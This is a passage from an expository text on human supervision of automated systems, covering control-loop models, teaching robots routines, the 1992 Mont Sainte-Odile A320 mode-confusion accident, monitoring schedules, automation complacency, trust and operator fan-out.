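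The levels are most useful for identifying what help the supervisor needs. Someone who keeps pressing the wrong key needs a better control. Someone who applies the wrong checklist needs a clearer picture of the situation, and someone with no applicable checklist needs a way to explore what might happen. Two of these supervisors could be at the same point in the intermediate loop, so a diagram of the loops wouldn't show the difference between them.

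Hawley and colleagues also use the levels to assign tasks. They would let either the person or the machine do skill-based tasks, divide rule-based tasks between them, and keep knowledge-based tasks for the person. Their reason was that software able to plan and decide was still rare, which was reasonable in 2005 but is much weaker now. That reason also depended on what computers could do at the time. Rasmussen's levels classify human behaviour, so they don't determine which tasks a machine can do.

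### Four loops at once

Hollnagel and his co-authors object to such levels for a different reason. They argue that control in Rasmussen's scheme operates on one level at a time and has to switch between levels, whereas a driver can hold the lane, overtake a lorry and monitor the fuel all at once. The objection seems fair when someone uses the levels as a flow chart, with control moving up a level when the rules run out. It is weaker when someone uses them to classify behaviour, since a person can steer by skill while reasoning about the route.

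Their own model has four loops running in parallel. Hollnagel and David Woods set out the general version in 2005 as the extended control model. In a car, the loops work as follows:

- Tracking holds the speed and the position in the lane, with corrections that take less than a second.
- Regulating chooses the target speed and the position relative to other traffic, over periods from a second to a minute.
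- Monitoring follows the state of the car and its surroundings, and makes plans for the two loops below, over periods from ten minutes to the whole trip.
- Targeting sets the destination and the standards for the drive.

"Monitoring" is broader here than in Sheridan's usage because it includes making plans. Targeting takes only a few minutes, mostly before the journey starts, but it governs the whole trip. An outer loop is slow because its decisions are infrequent, though each one may be quick.

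The extended control model also treats the person and the machine as one system. An analyst using it first establishes whether something is doing the tracking, and only then whether that is the driver or the cruise control. This suits a modern car, where tracking can pass between the two several times in a mile. The model also separates feedback from feedforward, which acts on what the driver expects before any error appears. Tracking is nearly all feedback, while setting a destination is nearly all feedforward. However, the model's four loops have no separate place for teaching a computer or learning from a finished trip, which Sheridan's intermediate and long loops depend on. Hollnagel and Woods's model is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the joint system is in control, while Sheridan's loops are better for working out what is left for the person to do.

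In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues applied the extended model to 22 airline crews in a research simulator. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 approach in which a change of wind forced them to break off the landing. The autopilot then quietly stopped following the heading they had selected, and a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two more. The other ten crews flew an Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam. The oil in one engine began to overheat, lightning caused a fault in the automatic thrust that no manual described, and a storm was about to close the airport they had just left.

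These scenarios strain every control loop at once. The 747 crews had to keep control of the aircraft while working out why it wasn't turning, and decide whether to land at once or diagnose the damage first. Woltjer and colleagues used recordings of what the crews said and did to trace which layers of control were active. Crews performed well when they moved between the layers frequently and regularly, and when they worked from procedures or longer-range plans instead of reacting to each event. The analysis agreed with ratings by industry experts, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results merely reflect how the model was built. It doesn't show whether moving between layers helps a crew stay in control or whether a crew already in control has more time to do it.

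## Planning the task and teaching the machine

The flight crews in the simulator did better when they worked from a plan, but a supervisor also has to teach the plan to a machine. The task can go wrong because the plan is bad, even if the machine follows it exactly, or because the supervisor gives the machine the wrong instructions.

### Choosing a plan without a formula

Suppose a supervisor on a ship is sending a battery-powered robot to inspect an undersea pipeline. To plan the trip, she needs a model of how the robot behaves, but it can be crude. It may be enough to know that the battery loses 10 per cent of its charge an hour, and that the camera captures more of the pipe when the robot moves slowly and close to it. She can ignore details such as the voltage at each motor.

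She also needs constraints and goals. A constraint rules out a plan whatever its other merits. Here, the robot has to come back with at least 15 per cent of its charge. Her goals are to see as much of the pipe as possible and to finish early. She has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Pipe seen clearly | Time | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 9 hours | 10% |
| B | 95% | 8 hours | 20% |
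| C | 83% | 6 hours | 40% |
| D | 85% | 5 hours | 50% |

Plan A breaks the battery rule. Plan C is worse than D on every measure, so she can drop it without deciding which measure matters most. She then has to choose between B, which shows ten percentage points more of the pipe, and D, which takes three hours less.

A computer could make this choice if it had an objective function, a formula that gives every possible result a single score. A simple one would be

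$$U = wc - t$$

where $c$ is the percentage of pipe seen, $t$ is the time in hours, and $w$ is the number of hours that one more percentage point is worth. Plan B scores higher than D if $95w - 8 > 85w - 5$, which means that $w$ has to be more than 0.3.

The supervisor probably has no such number in mind, and no single number is likely to be right. The extra ten points might include the joint that leaked in March, or they might only cover a stretch that another team inspected last week. An extra hour hardly matters until the ship has to leave, and then it matters a great deal. A complete formula would have to cover all this, and she would have to write it before she knew which parts would matter.

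People often settle for a plan that is good enough on each count, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The supervisor might ask to see 90 per cent of the pipe in under seven hours. No plan meets both targets, so she has to relax one. She can choose plan B if she allows eight hours, or plan D if she accepts 85 per cent. The computer can help by working out what she would gain from each concession, while she decides which one to make. If it ranks the plans with a weight that a programmer chose, the programmer has made the trade-off for her, and she may never notice.

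### Rehearsing the plan

Some planning aids let a person and a computer work on the plan together. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe one in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*. It is for a robot arm that looks after a box of experiments, a job like one that might come up in space. The robot unbolts the cover, swaps a battery, tightens two bolts and holds finished crystals up to a camera. It isn't dexterous enough to remove the heat-shielding blanket over the box, so a person removes it at the start and puts it back at the end. A person also looks at each crystal and decides whether to return it to the box.

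The software schedules the person's actions together with the robot's. For example, the person has to be watching the display while the robot is holding up a crystal. The user can interrupt and ask for changes, and the software then makes a new plan that follows the request as far as it can without breaking its hard constraints, which include the safety precautions. This division of work is sensible because designers can write down many safety limits in advance, while the best order for the day's experiments may depend on something only the astronaut knows.

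Kortenkamp and colleagues also let the user move a three-dimensional model of the arm before moving the real one. This rehearsal is good at catching instructions that don't do what the supervisor meant, such as one that would swing the arm through a cover nobody has removed yet. It is worse at catching false assumptions about the world, because the simulation usually contains the same assumptions as the plan.

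The supervisor can partly get round this by changing the assumptions and rerunning the simulation. Suppose a cold current makes the pipeline robot use 15 per cent of its charge an hour instead of 10. Under plan D, the robot still returns with 25 per cent left. Plan B needs 120 per cent of a full charge, so the robot stops on the seabed after six hours and forty minutes. If the supervisor isn't sure about the current, she has a good reason to choose D, even if she doesn't know what a percentage point of pipe is worth.

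### Showing and naming

A supervisor can teach a plan to a machine in two basic ways. In an analogue command, the supervisor shows the movement, for example by pushing a joystick or by moving an arm that the robot's arm copies. In a symbolic command, the supervisor names the action by pressing a key or typing a word. Some instructions are easier to give one way than the other. Describing the exact position and angle of a nut takes six numbers, but an operator can just put the robot's hand on it. An instruction such as "if the nut is still on the bolt, turn it again", however, is hard to express with a gesture.

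Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, describe a system that combines both kinds of command. Thurston Brooks built it as a master's student at MIT, with undersea work in mind, and named it SUPERMAN, for "supervisory manipulation". Its arm was a modified version of the paired arms from Argonne. To teach it to remove a nut, the operator would:

1. put the robot's hand on the nut and press a button to record the position;
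2. set the force of the grip;
3. turn the hand through 180 degrees and record that position too;
4. enter a short pull away from the bolt;
5. enter a conditional branch, an instruction whose next step depends on a measurement.

The branch depends on how hard the nut resists the pull. If the force is above a set level, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. If the force is lower, the nut is free and the routine ends. The operator doesn't have to know how many turns the nut needs, because the arm tests whether it is free after each turn.

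The operator can also declare the routine "relative" so that it can be reused on other nuts. When the operator puts the hand on another nut and presses the button, the computer shifts all the recorded positions to fit the new starting point. A routine for dropping the nut in a box can be "absolute", since the box stays in the same place. The operator can join the two routines and run both with one button.

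A good routine also has to deal with failure. The routine for screwing in a bolt distinguishes three outcomes. If the bolt is hard to turn during the first revolution, it has gone in crooked. If it then comes away with a light pull, the threads haven't caught. Otherwise, the arm keeps turning the bolt until it is tight. Someone has to think of these possibilities beforehand, which makes teaching more work than demonstrating the job once.

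Brooks and Sheridan call SUPERMAN's language explicit because the operator spells out the steps. In an implicit language, the operator would say "open the valve" and the computer would work out the steps. Implicit commands are shorter, but they save time only if the computer can plan quickly. Brooks and Sheridan expected languages to become gradually more implicit as computers got faster, and people now give coding agents whole plans in ordinary English.

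They didn't think ordinary language was always best, however. A surgeon in an operating room says "scalpel" rather than a polite sentence, because a short code is quicker when both sides know exactly what it means.

### The SUPERMAN experiments

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. Two used master-slave control, in which one arm copies the movements of another, as in the Argonne arms. One of these had force reflection, which lets the operator feel resistance, and the other did not. In the remaining two, the operator set the speed of movement with a joystick or switches. Operators watched through one or two television views.

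The six tasks were meant to represent undersea work:

| Task | Operator's part under supervisory control | Manual modes that were faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Press a button | Master-slave with force reflection |
| Return the tool | Press a button | Master-slave with force reflection |
| Remove a nut | Put the hand on the nut, then signal | Master-slave with force reflection |
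| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Grasp each block and choose its bucket | Both master-slave modes |
| Open or close a valve | Put the hand on the valve, then signal | None with one view, the simpler modes with two |
| Fill a bucket by shovel | Choose where to dig | Both master-slave modes |

Overall, supervisory control was faster than every manual mode except master-slave control with force reflection. The two exceptions without force reflection were sorting and digging, because the operator has to choose a new block or digging place every time and can see whether the hand is holding a block, so feeling it adds little. Supervisory control helped most with fetching and returning the tool, where the rack's position was known and the operator only had to press a button.

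Force-reflecting control was only slightly faster than supervisory control, and it produced more errors. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan's shorter account of the same work, attributes the difference in speed to the time the computer spent converting coordinates, calculating paths and checking sensors. People also moved more fluidly, adapting as they went, while the computer followed rigid paths. In principle a computer could copy the operator's best path and be at least as fast, so this result reflects the routines of 1979 more than supervisory control in general.

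Supervisory control also introduced a new kind of error. When sorting blocks, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm delivered the block to the wrong bucket. An operator moving the block by hand would have had several seconds to notice where it was going.

The evidence comes from about 680 runs by only seven people. Brooks, the experienced operator, had more than 200 hours of practice, four trained operators had about 20 hours each, and two novices had three hours each. Three people did each of the first four tasks, and only one person did the valve and digging tasks. The novices gained more from supervisory control than the trained operators did, which makes sense because the computer's part of the job took the same time for every operator.

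The full design called for 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced the number partly by calculating the supervisory times for the nut and valve tasks. They took the time people needed to reach the nut or valve by hand and added the computer's fixed time for the rest of the task. This is a reasonable estimate, but it leaves out any trouble the operator might have handing over to the computer.

They did not test delayed signals or a television picture with a low frame rate, because that part of the system wasn't ready. They argued that such conditions could only make direct manual control worse, so their experiments tested it under the most favorable conditions. This is probably right, and it fits the advantage Hill and Bliss found with a three-second delay. But a delay would also slow an operator using supervisory control when placing the hand on a nut, so the benefit would depend on how much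 of the task still needed a person.

The same experiments were also meant to test an idea from Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank, who expected supervisory control to become faster than manual control once a task was complex enough, counting programming time. Brooks and Sheridan had no independent measure of complexity, so they tried to infer it from how long each task took by hand. But the nut and valve tasks swapped places in the complexity ranking when the operator changed from a joystick to switches, which shouldn't happen if complexity is a property of the task. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted the idea.

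Supervisory control may also be less tiring than manual control, which could matter more for long jobs. Operators complained of tiredness and boredom during manual runs, so Brooks and Sheridan had to give them rests between runs. They ran the supervised trials back to back without noticing such complaints. They hadn't planned this comparison and only noticed the difference afterwards, so it is weak evidence at best. The result could also change with longer sessions, since watching a machine for hours is tiring in a different way.

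### When teaching pays for itself

Brooks and Sheridan divide the time for a supervised task into two parts:

$$T = t_I + t_P$$

Here $t_I$ is the initialisation time, which the operator spends getting the machine to the right starting point, and $t_P$ is the time the computer takes to perform the task. The formula has no term for teaching. This is reasonable if the routine already exists, but an operator facing a new task has to decide whether writing one is worth the effort.

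Suppose removing a nut by hand takes 60 seconds. With a routine it takes 10 seconds to put the hand on the nut and 30 seconds for the computer to remove it, which saves 20 seconds each time. If teaching the routine takes 100 seconds, the number of runs needed to recover that time is

$$n = \frac{t_{\text{teach}}}{t_{\text{manual}} - (t_I + t_P)} = \frac{100}{60 - (10 + 30)} = 5$$

Both methods take 300 seconds for five nuts. For six or more, the routine takes less time in total. For two nuts, the operator should do the job by hand.

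The answer is sensitive to small changes because it depends on the difference between two similar times. If murky water increases the initialisation from 10 seconds to 25 without affecting the manual time, the saving falls to 5 seconds per run and the routine needs 20 runs to break even. Similarly, if one run in ten fails and takes 100 seconds to sort out, the average supervised run takes 50 seconds instead of 40, and the break-even point doubles to ten runs.

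Joining tasks together can save time. If ten nuts are in known positions relative to one another, the operator may have to initialise the arm only once. Teaching and running the whole job then takes $100 + 10 + 300 = 410$ seconds, compared with 600 by hand. This total excludes any extra time for teaching the spacing of the nuts. Brooks and Sheridan suggested that such chains might let supervisory control outperform even force-reflecting control, but left this for future work.

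The calculation also changes if the scarce resource is the supervisor's time. Each nut occupies the operator for 60 seconds by hand but only 10 with the routine, as long as she can safely do something else while the arm is working. She saves 50 seconds of her own time per nut and recovers the time spent teaching after two nuts. A routine that saves little elapsed time may therefore be very useful to someone supervising four machines.

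### Command languages and plays

Chu, Crooks and Freedy found a similar pattern in a four-year project for the US Office of Naval Research, described in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (1980). They report that commands which operators defined in advance significantly reduced the time for repetitive tasks, and that the benefit grew with practice. Organising the commands also helped reduce errors in a complex task. Higher-level commands, which combined several actions, helped when a task consisted of separate steps with simple movements, or when the operator couldn't see well.

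The last finding is useful because it covers a condition that the SUPERMAN experiments left out, and it makes sense because an operator with a poor view has the most to gain from not having to steer. The project's first year, however, had shown that automation should not be added indiscriminately. When the computer coordinated the arm's joints so that the operator could move the hand directly, both time and errors fell significantly. When it moved the arm automatically to stored locations, performance did not immediately improve, although this method looked promising for some well-specified tasks.

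Chu and colleagues organised their language as a hierarchy. Each task has a goal, an object to act on, and a sequence of smaller tasks that achieve the goal. The operator can give a command at whichever level suits the job, and the computer works out the levels below. The display shows what the machine is doing at the level of the command, so an operator who thinks in terms of "remove the cover" doesn't have to read a list of joint movements. It can also show the commands still waiting to run, which saves the operator from remembering them.

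Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a related idea, delegation by "plays". The term comes from team sports, where a captain can call a play with one word and every player knows roughly what to do but still adapts to the opponents. A play gives the automation a goal and a set of acceptable ways to reach it, and leaves some details open.

For example, the operator of the four survey aircraft might call a play named "search the strip" and specify only the strip and the deadline. The computer would then choose the aircraft, routes and heights. If the operator knows there is low cloud over the headland, she can set the height there herself and leave the rest to the computer. She may add several such details on a quiet day, or give only the name when she is in a hurry. This is the main difference from the nut routine, which repeats the same taught steps and lets the operator choose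 only where to start.

A play's short name is convenient, but it can hide many assumptions. "Search the strip" might include permission to fly over houses, and an operator who has forgotten this may send the aircraft over them unintentionally. Someone also has to write the plays beforehand. If a play takes a designer eight hours to write and saves an operator two minutes per use, it must be used 240 times to save as much time as it took to write. That is unrealistic for one operator with an unusual job, but a team of twenty would need only twelve uses each.

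Operators with a library of plays can also be tempted to use one that nearly fits. An operator who has no play for following a moving ship might call "search the strip" repeatedly, each time a little farther along. This may work, but she is now steering the aircraft through a play meant to relieve her of steering, and she would probably do better to control one aircraft directly.

### The digits 33

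A short command can be very dangerous when the same symbols have two meanings. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg crashed into a wooded mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the crew changed their landing plan in the last minutes before the crash. They had intended to follow a radio beam towards one end of the runway, then circle round and land from the other. Air traffic control warned them that circling would mean a delay, and the aircraft's altitude and speed ruled out flying straight in from the second end. They therefore chose to fly the complete approach procedure for that end, which had no radio beam to follow down, so they had to set the descent themselves.

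The A320's autopilot could hold either an angle of descent, in degrees, or a rate of descent, in feet per minute. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* explains that pilots changed between the two modes with a toggle switch. The panel showed the rate in hundreds, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33, the same digits as an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, although *Airbus A320-111*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says the cockpit conversation suggests that the crew intended the angle.

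The two are very different. For an aircraft with ground speed $v$, a descent angle $\gamma$ gives a rate of descent of

$$v \tan \gamma$$

At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees means descending at roughly 820 feet a minute. The same digits read as a vertical speed mean 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast.

This looks like a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, but nobody proved that it happened. The investigators kept several theories and did not rule out a fault in the autopilot's control panel. One theory, in their chapter *Recommendations concerning the crew*, is that the crew gave an unintended command because they misunderstood the autopilot's vertical modes. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them in an A320.

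Even the theory of an unintended command has more than one version. Adenot and Nehme, in the course slides *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, suggest that the captain may have forgotten to leave the rate mode before entering 3.3. Or he may have meant to use the rate mode and entered the number from his briefing out of habit. A clearer mode indicator might have helped in the first case, where he had the wrong mode. In the second, he knew the mode but entered the wrong number, so the indicator would only have confirmed what he already believed.

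If either version is correct, the plan was sound and the autopilot worked correctly. It measured the descent and compared it with the set point, and the two matched. The error was in the teaching, so only someone who remembered the plan could have recognised it. The crew could still have noticed it while monitoring, but a descent of 3,300 feet a minute leaves little time.

A month after the accident, the investigators approved a warning from the French aviation authority to airlines about confusing the two modes. The authority asked the airlines to check their procedures, their manuals and what their crews knew. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the investigators also concluded that the design of the controls for the vertical modes could have contributed to the accident.

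Better training would help with the first version of the error and perhaps less with the second, since people who know a system well still act from habit. Reading the command back doesn't necessarily help. If one pilot says "three point three" and the other repeats it, they have confirmed the digits but not the units. Showing them what the command will do would be more useful. From 5,000 feet above the ground at 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent reaches the surface after about 14 nautical miles, while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute reaches it after about 3.5. A line on a map ending in the mountains would have shown the difference, whichever mistake the captain had made.

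## Monitoring the machine at work

Once a machine is running, the supervisor has to notice if the results go wrong, whether the cause is a bad plan, a wrong instruction or a fault. Supervisors seldom watch one thing continuously. They check the machine between other tasks, and when they aren't looking, they depend on their mental model of what it is probably doing.

### Readings and predictions

The supervisor of the pipeline robot expects its battery to lose 10 per cent of its charge an hour. After one hour the gauge shows 86 per cent, and after two hours 71. Neither reading is low enough to set off an alarm, and they are worrying only because her mental model predicts 90 and 80.

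Neither the prediction nor the gauge is exact, so the best estimate of the true charge lies somewhere between them:

$$\hat{x} = p + K(z - p)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $z$ is the reading, and $K$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much she relies on the gauge. At 0 she would ignore the gauge, and at 1 she would take its reading as her estimate. With $K$ at one half, her estimate after the first hour is 88 per cent. An engineer can calculate the best $K$ from the usual errors of the prediction and the gauge. People do something similar by judgement, and can rely on the gauge too much or too little.

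The gap has grown from four points, which an inaccurate gauge could explain, to nine points in the same direction. Random errors would fall on both sides of the prediction. The current may be stronger than she assumed, the battery may be failing, or the gauge may be drifting. She can tell that an eight-hour trip is now a bad idea without knowing which of these is the cause.

Many gaps don't matter because the system corrects them itself. A room with a thermostat, for example, gets slightly too cold several times a day, and the owner can rightly ignore it. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, defines failure detection as detecting a lasting change that keeps the outputs out of range so long that the system can't correct it by itself.

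### How often to look

A person can look closely at only one place at a time. Moray notes that peripheral vision gives little useful information except that something is changing, so an operator in front of a wide panel has to look from dial to dial. The psychologist John Senders proposed a rule for dividing these looks, taken from the sampling theorem in communications engineering.

The bandwidth of a signal, $W$, is the frequency of its fastest fluctuation, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). To follow the signal, a person has to look at it $2W$ times a second. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, for example, takes at least 20 seconds to swing up and down once, so it needs a look every 10 seconds. An operator with three dials might have this schedule:

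| Bandwidth | Looks per second | Time between looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 0.1 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.2 | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds |

The three dials together need 0.7 looks a second, or 42 a minute. If each look takes one second, including eye movement, the operator spends 70 per cent of the time on the dials. If each look takes a second and a half, the dials need 105 per cent of the operator's time, and the operator will miss something even with full concentration.

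Some displays take much longer to read than others, and an operator who is reading one cannot properly see anything else. Moray and a colleague recorded where radar operators were looking, second by second. The operators seldom looked at the "tote", a board with a lot of hard-to-read information. But an operator who was looking at it had a 69 per cent chance of still looking at it a second later, compared with 40 per cent for the symbol of a fighter aircraft. If these chances stay the same from second to second, 33 per cent of looks at the tote last at least another three seconds, compared with 6 per cent for the fighter.

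Moray describes a test of the rule that Senders and three colleagues published in 1966. People watched four voltmeters whose needles moved randomly at different speeds, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a set limit. In such experiments, beginners scan the dials in many different ways, and some simply go round them clockwise. After several hours of practice, the number of times they look at each dial comes close to the number the rule gives. Moray concludes that each person has by then built an internal statistical model of the dials, without being able to describe it. Senders also found that pilots' eye movements fitted the rule better than the pilots' own accounts of where they looked.

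The rule doesn't always hold. Another researcher failed to get the same result in a related task, and suggested that people follow the rule only when they are working near their limit. When they have effort to spare, they make up conscious strategies, which are often worse. In an experiment by Moray and two colleagues, the participants controlled how fast the information arrived and settled into looking at fixed intervals.

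There are also good reasons to depart from the rule, which treats every dial as equally important and unrelated to the others. If two tanks share a pipe, checking one gives some information about the other. A needle in mid-range can usually go unchecked for longer than one near its limit. The sampling theorem is also about reconstructing a complete curve afterwards, from readings before and after each moment, whereas a supervisor has only the readings so far. So $2W$ is a useful first estimate of the demand on the operator, but it can be too high or too low for a particular job.

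### What a look is worth

Senders's rule leaves out what the supervisor gives up by looking, such as time for other work. In 1970 Sheridan published a method for choosing how long to wait between looks that takes this into account. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available. As that information ages, the setting gradually suits the process less well.

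The average value per second, if the supervisor looks every $T$ seconds, is

$$\bar{V}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T E(t)\,dt - \frac{C}{T}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a look, and $E(t)$ is the value per second that the supervisor can expect when the last reading is $t$ seconds old. To find $E(t)$, the analyst takes each possible reading, works out how the process might have drifted after $t$ seconds, and picks the control setting with the highest expected value. The analyst then averages over all the readings that might have turned up. This puts a value on a look before anyone knows what it will show.

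Suppose a process earns 1 point a second just after a look, and 0.01 points a second less for every second that the reading ages. A look costs 8 points. Then

$$\bar{V}(T) = 1 - \frac{0.01\,T}{2} - \frac{8}{T}$$

This is highest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8}{0.01}} = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

The supervisor then earns 0.6 points a second. Looking every 20 seconds reduces this to 0.5 because the frequent looks use up too many points. Looking every 80 seconds also reduces it to 0.5, because the information gets too old. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore loses only a sixth of the value, so the supervisor doesn't need a precise schedule.

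Because of the square root, she should look only twice as often if the process drifts four times faster. If a look takes four times as much effort, perhaps because she has to walk to another room, she should wait twice as long between looks. The loss can't keep rising in a straight line, as it does in this example, because a very old reading is no worse than no reading. If looking takes enough effort, the best policy is to choose a setting that suits average conditions and not look at all.

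### Why people fall short of the best schedule

Sheridan and Rouse (1972) tested people on a task of this kind in *Supervisory sampling and control*. The participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how far ahead to predict before looking again. Their score combined a penalty for each look with the square of their prediction errors. They tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when these were best, so they looked too often.

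This is the opposite of the usual worry about people who supervise machines. The participants may have given large errors more weight than the scoring did, or thought the signal changed faster than it did. Sheridan and Rouse investigated whether people misjudged the signal by working out which signal would have made each person's choices nearly optimal. A person can therefore make sensible choices for the process they imagine and still do badly on the real one.

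Moray's review of the psychology suggests several other reasons. People can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but only about three if new items keep replacing old ones, as they do when someone is scanning dials. They give too much weight to the first events they see and are slow to change their minds. They also tend to ask for too much information and then make too little use of it. Keeping track of when to look next is an additional task that competes with the others.

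Computer displays can make monitoring harder. On an old panel, the operator only had to turn towards a dial, but with a computer display he or she may have to remember that a variable exists and call it up. Moray mentions a widely used keyboard with a "no scroll" key where a resting wrist could easily press it. Pressing the key froze the screen without any warning, so the operator could keep checking it at the right intervals without getting any new information.

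### When automation does the watching

Each look in Sheridan and Rouse's experiment gave the person useful information, but a supervisor who checks an automatic monitor usually finds only that it has worked again. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). In four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant then had to notice and deal with.

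The routine caught a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for one group of participants and a constant 56.25 per cent for another. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants who worked with a constant routine detected about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those who worked with a variable one detected about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

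The variable routine caught about 72 per cent of malfunctions on average, between the two constant levels, so the average number of failures doesn't explain why people watched it so much better. Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed the poorer monitoring of the constant routines to complacency, and it seems plausible that a routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it. When they removed the joystick and fuel tasks in a second experiment, people detected failures very well with either kind of routine. The participants in the first experiment could evidently have seen the failures but were attending to the other tasks.

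The same group later moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen and the effect remained, so the gauges' earlier position at the edge of the participants' view does not fully explain it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that experts are susceptible too and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the effect. The main limit of these experiments is the high failure rate, since even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in an airliner. Molloy and Parasuraman also tried a routine that failed only once in a session, and many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure. That is closer to real work, although half an hour in a laboratory is still very different from years of flights without a fault.

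### Losing vigilance and choosing not to look

People can miss a failure for very different reasons. One is a loss of vigilance, where they keep watching but get worse at detecting what they are watching for. The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth's studies in the 1940s. His participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They had nothing else to do, but they missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

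The other cause is that the supervisor has decided to spend the time on something else. That can be sensible. Suppose a camera on a survey aircraft develops a fault once in 100 hours, on average, and only a check will reveal it. Each hour of useless pictures costs £100 and each check costs £2 of the operator's time. The same trade-off as before gives a best interval of roughly

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda L}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2}{0.01 \times 100}} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

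where $\lambda$ is the number of faults per hour and $L$ is the loss for each hour that a fault continues. On this schedule, the average fault lasts an hour before the operator finds it, and an unlucky one lasts nearly two. Anyone investigating the unlucky one could easily call the operator complacent, although checking more often would have cost more than it saved.

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later made this objection to the research on complacency, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency because even an operator who checks on the best possible schedule will miss some. A researcher has to establish how often the operator should have looked, and then show that he or she looked less often. The 1993 experiment is good evidence that people detect fewer failures of steady automation when they are busy, but it is weaker evidence that they were behaving unreasonably, because it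 didn't make this comparison.

Breaks and shorter shifts should help a supervisor whose vigilance is declining, but they won't do much for one who rarely checks the gauge because other work seems more important. That supervisor needs an easier way to check, a better idea of the failure rate, or less other work. Records of eye movements can help distinguish the two, since a supervisor whose vigilance has declined looks at the gauge without reacting, while one occupied with other work hardly looks at it.

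### Trust and checking

The operator in the camera example believes faults occur once in 100 hours and correctly calculates that she should check every two hours. If they actually occur once in 25 hours, she ought to check every hour. If she believes the rate is once in 25 hours when it is once in 100, she will waste half her checks.

Sheridan and Hennessy argue that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, and that its actual trustworthiness has no direct influence. If a reliable system seems unreliable, the operator may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions. Beyond some point the operator will prefer to do the job by hand, which may be more efficient because the checking takes longer than the work.

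They divide trust into two questions: whether the operator can predict what the system will do, and whether the result will be desirable. A valve that always sticks in cold weather is undesirable but predictable, so an operator can plan around it. The operator also has to judge whether the system's reports about itself are reliable. Someone may trust a pump but not the light that should come on when the pump fails.

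Sheridan and Hennessy hold that trust becomes more accurate with experience, provided that the system gives reasonable feedback. An automatic monitor may give very little. When it misses a fault and the operator hasn't checked, the operator sees no sign of a problem, and their trust can increase because of a failure that should have reduced it. An operator who seldom checks therefore has little evidence for deciding how often to check.

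Sheridan and Hennessy expect a novice to distrust a new system, but they cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relatively inexperienced operators could hand a task to a computer. The operators sometimes did so even when readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

Sheridan and Hennessy suggest checking how accurate an operator's trust is by asking her to predict outcomes and say how likely they are. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that each of 20 commands will work, and only 14 do. She expected 18, so she is probably overconfident and needs better training or information. The US Weather Service had by then collected such forecasts for some years and given forecasters modest feedback on them. The method works better for common events than for rare ones, because it would take years to test a belief about a fault that happens once in 10,000 hours.

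In 2004, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson used a version of the 1993 task and found that people detected more failures when told about the conditions that made the automation less reliable. Such warnings seem better than asking people to be more careful all the time, because people can save their checks for when checking is most useful.

### Supervising several machines

A supervisor can use the time between looks to run other machines. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, depends on how long each one can work acceptably without attention. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this the neglect time, $NT$, and the time needed to deal with the machine the interaction time, $IT$. Then

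$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator has time to deal with three others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 4.

This assumes that the machines politely take turns. In practice two may need help together, and one has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time, $WT$, which includes time in the queue and time when the operator hasn't yet noticed that a machine needs help:

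$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the fan-out drops to $90/45 + 1 = 3$. An operator who monitors badly can therefore handle fewer machines, even if he or she deals with each one quickly.

Both formulas treat the machines as identical and use average times. They leave out the time it takes to remember what a machine was doing, unless the interaction time includes it. They also count a machine's performance as acceptable until its neglect time runs out, though it may have been getting worse for a while by then. An operator with the maximum number of machines under the first formula has no time to plan or deal with an emergency. For example, four robots that each need 30 seconds of her time in every 120 keep her continuously busy.

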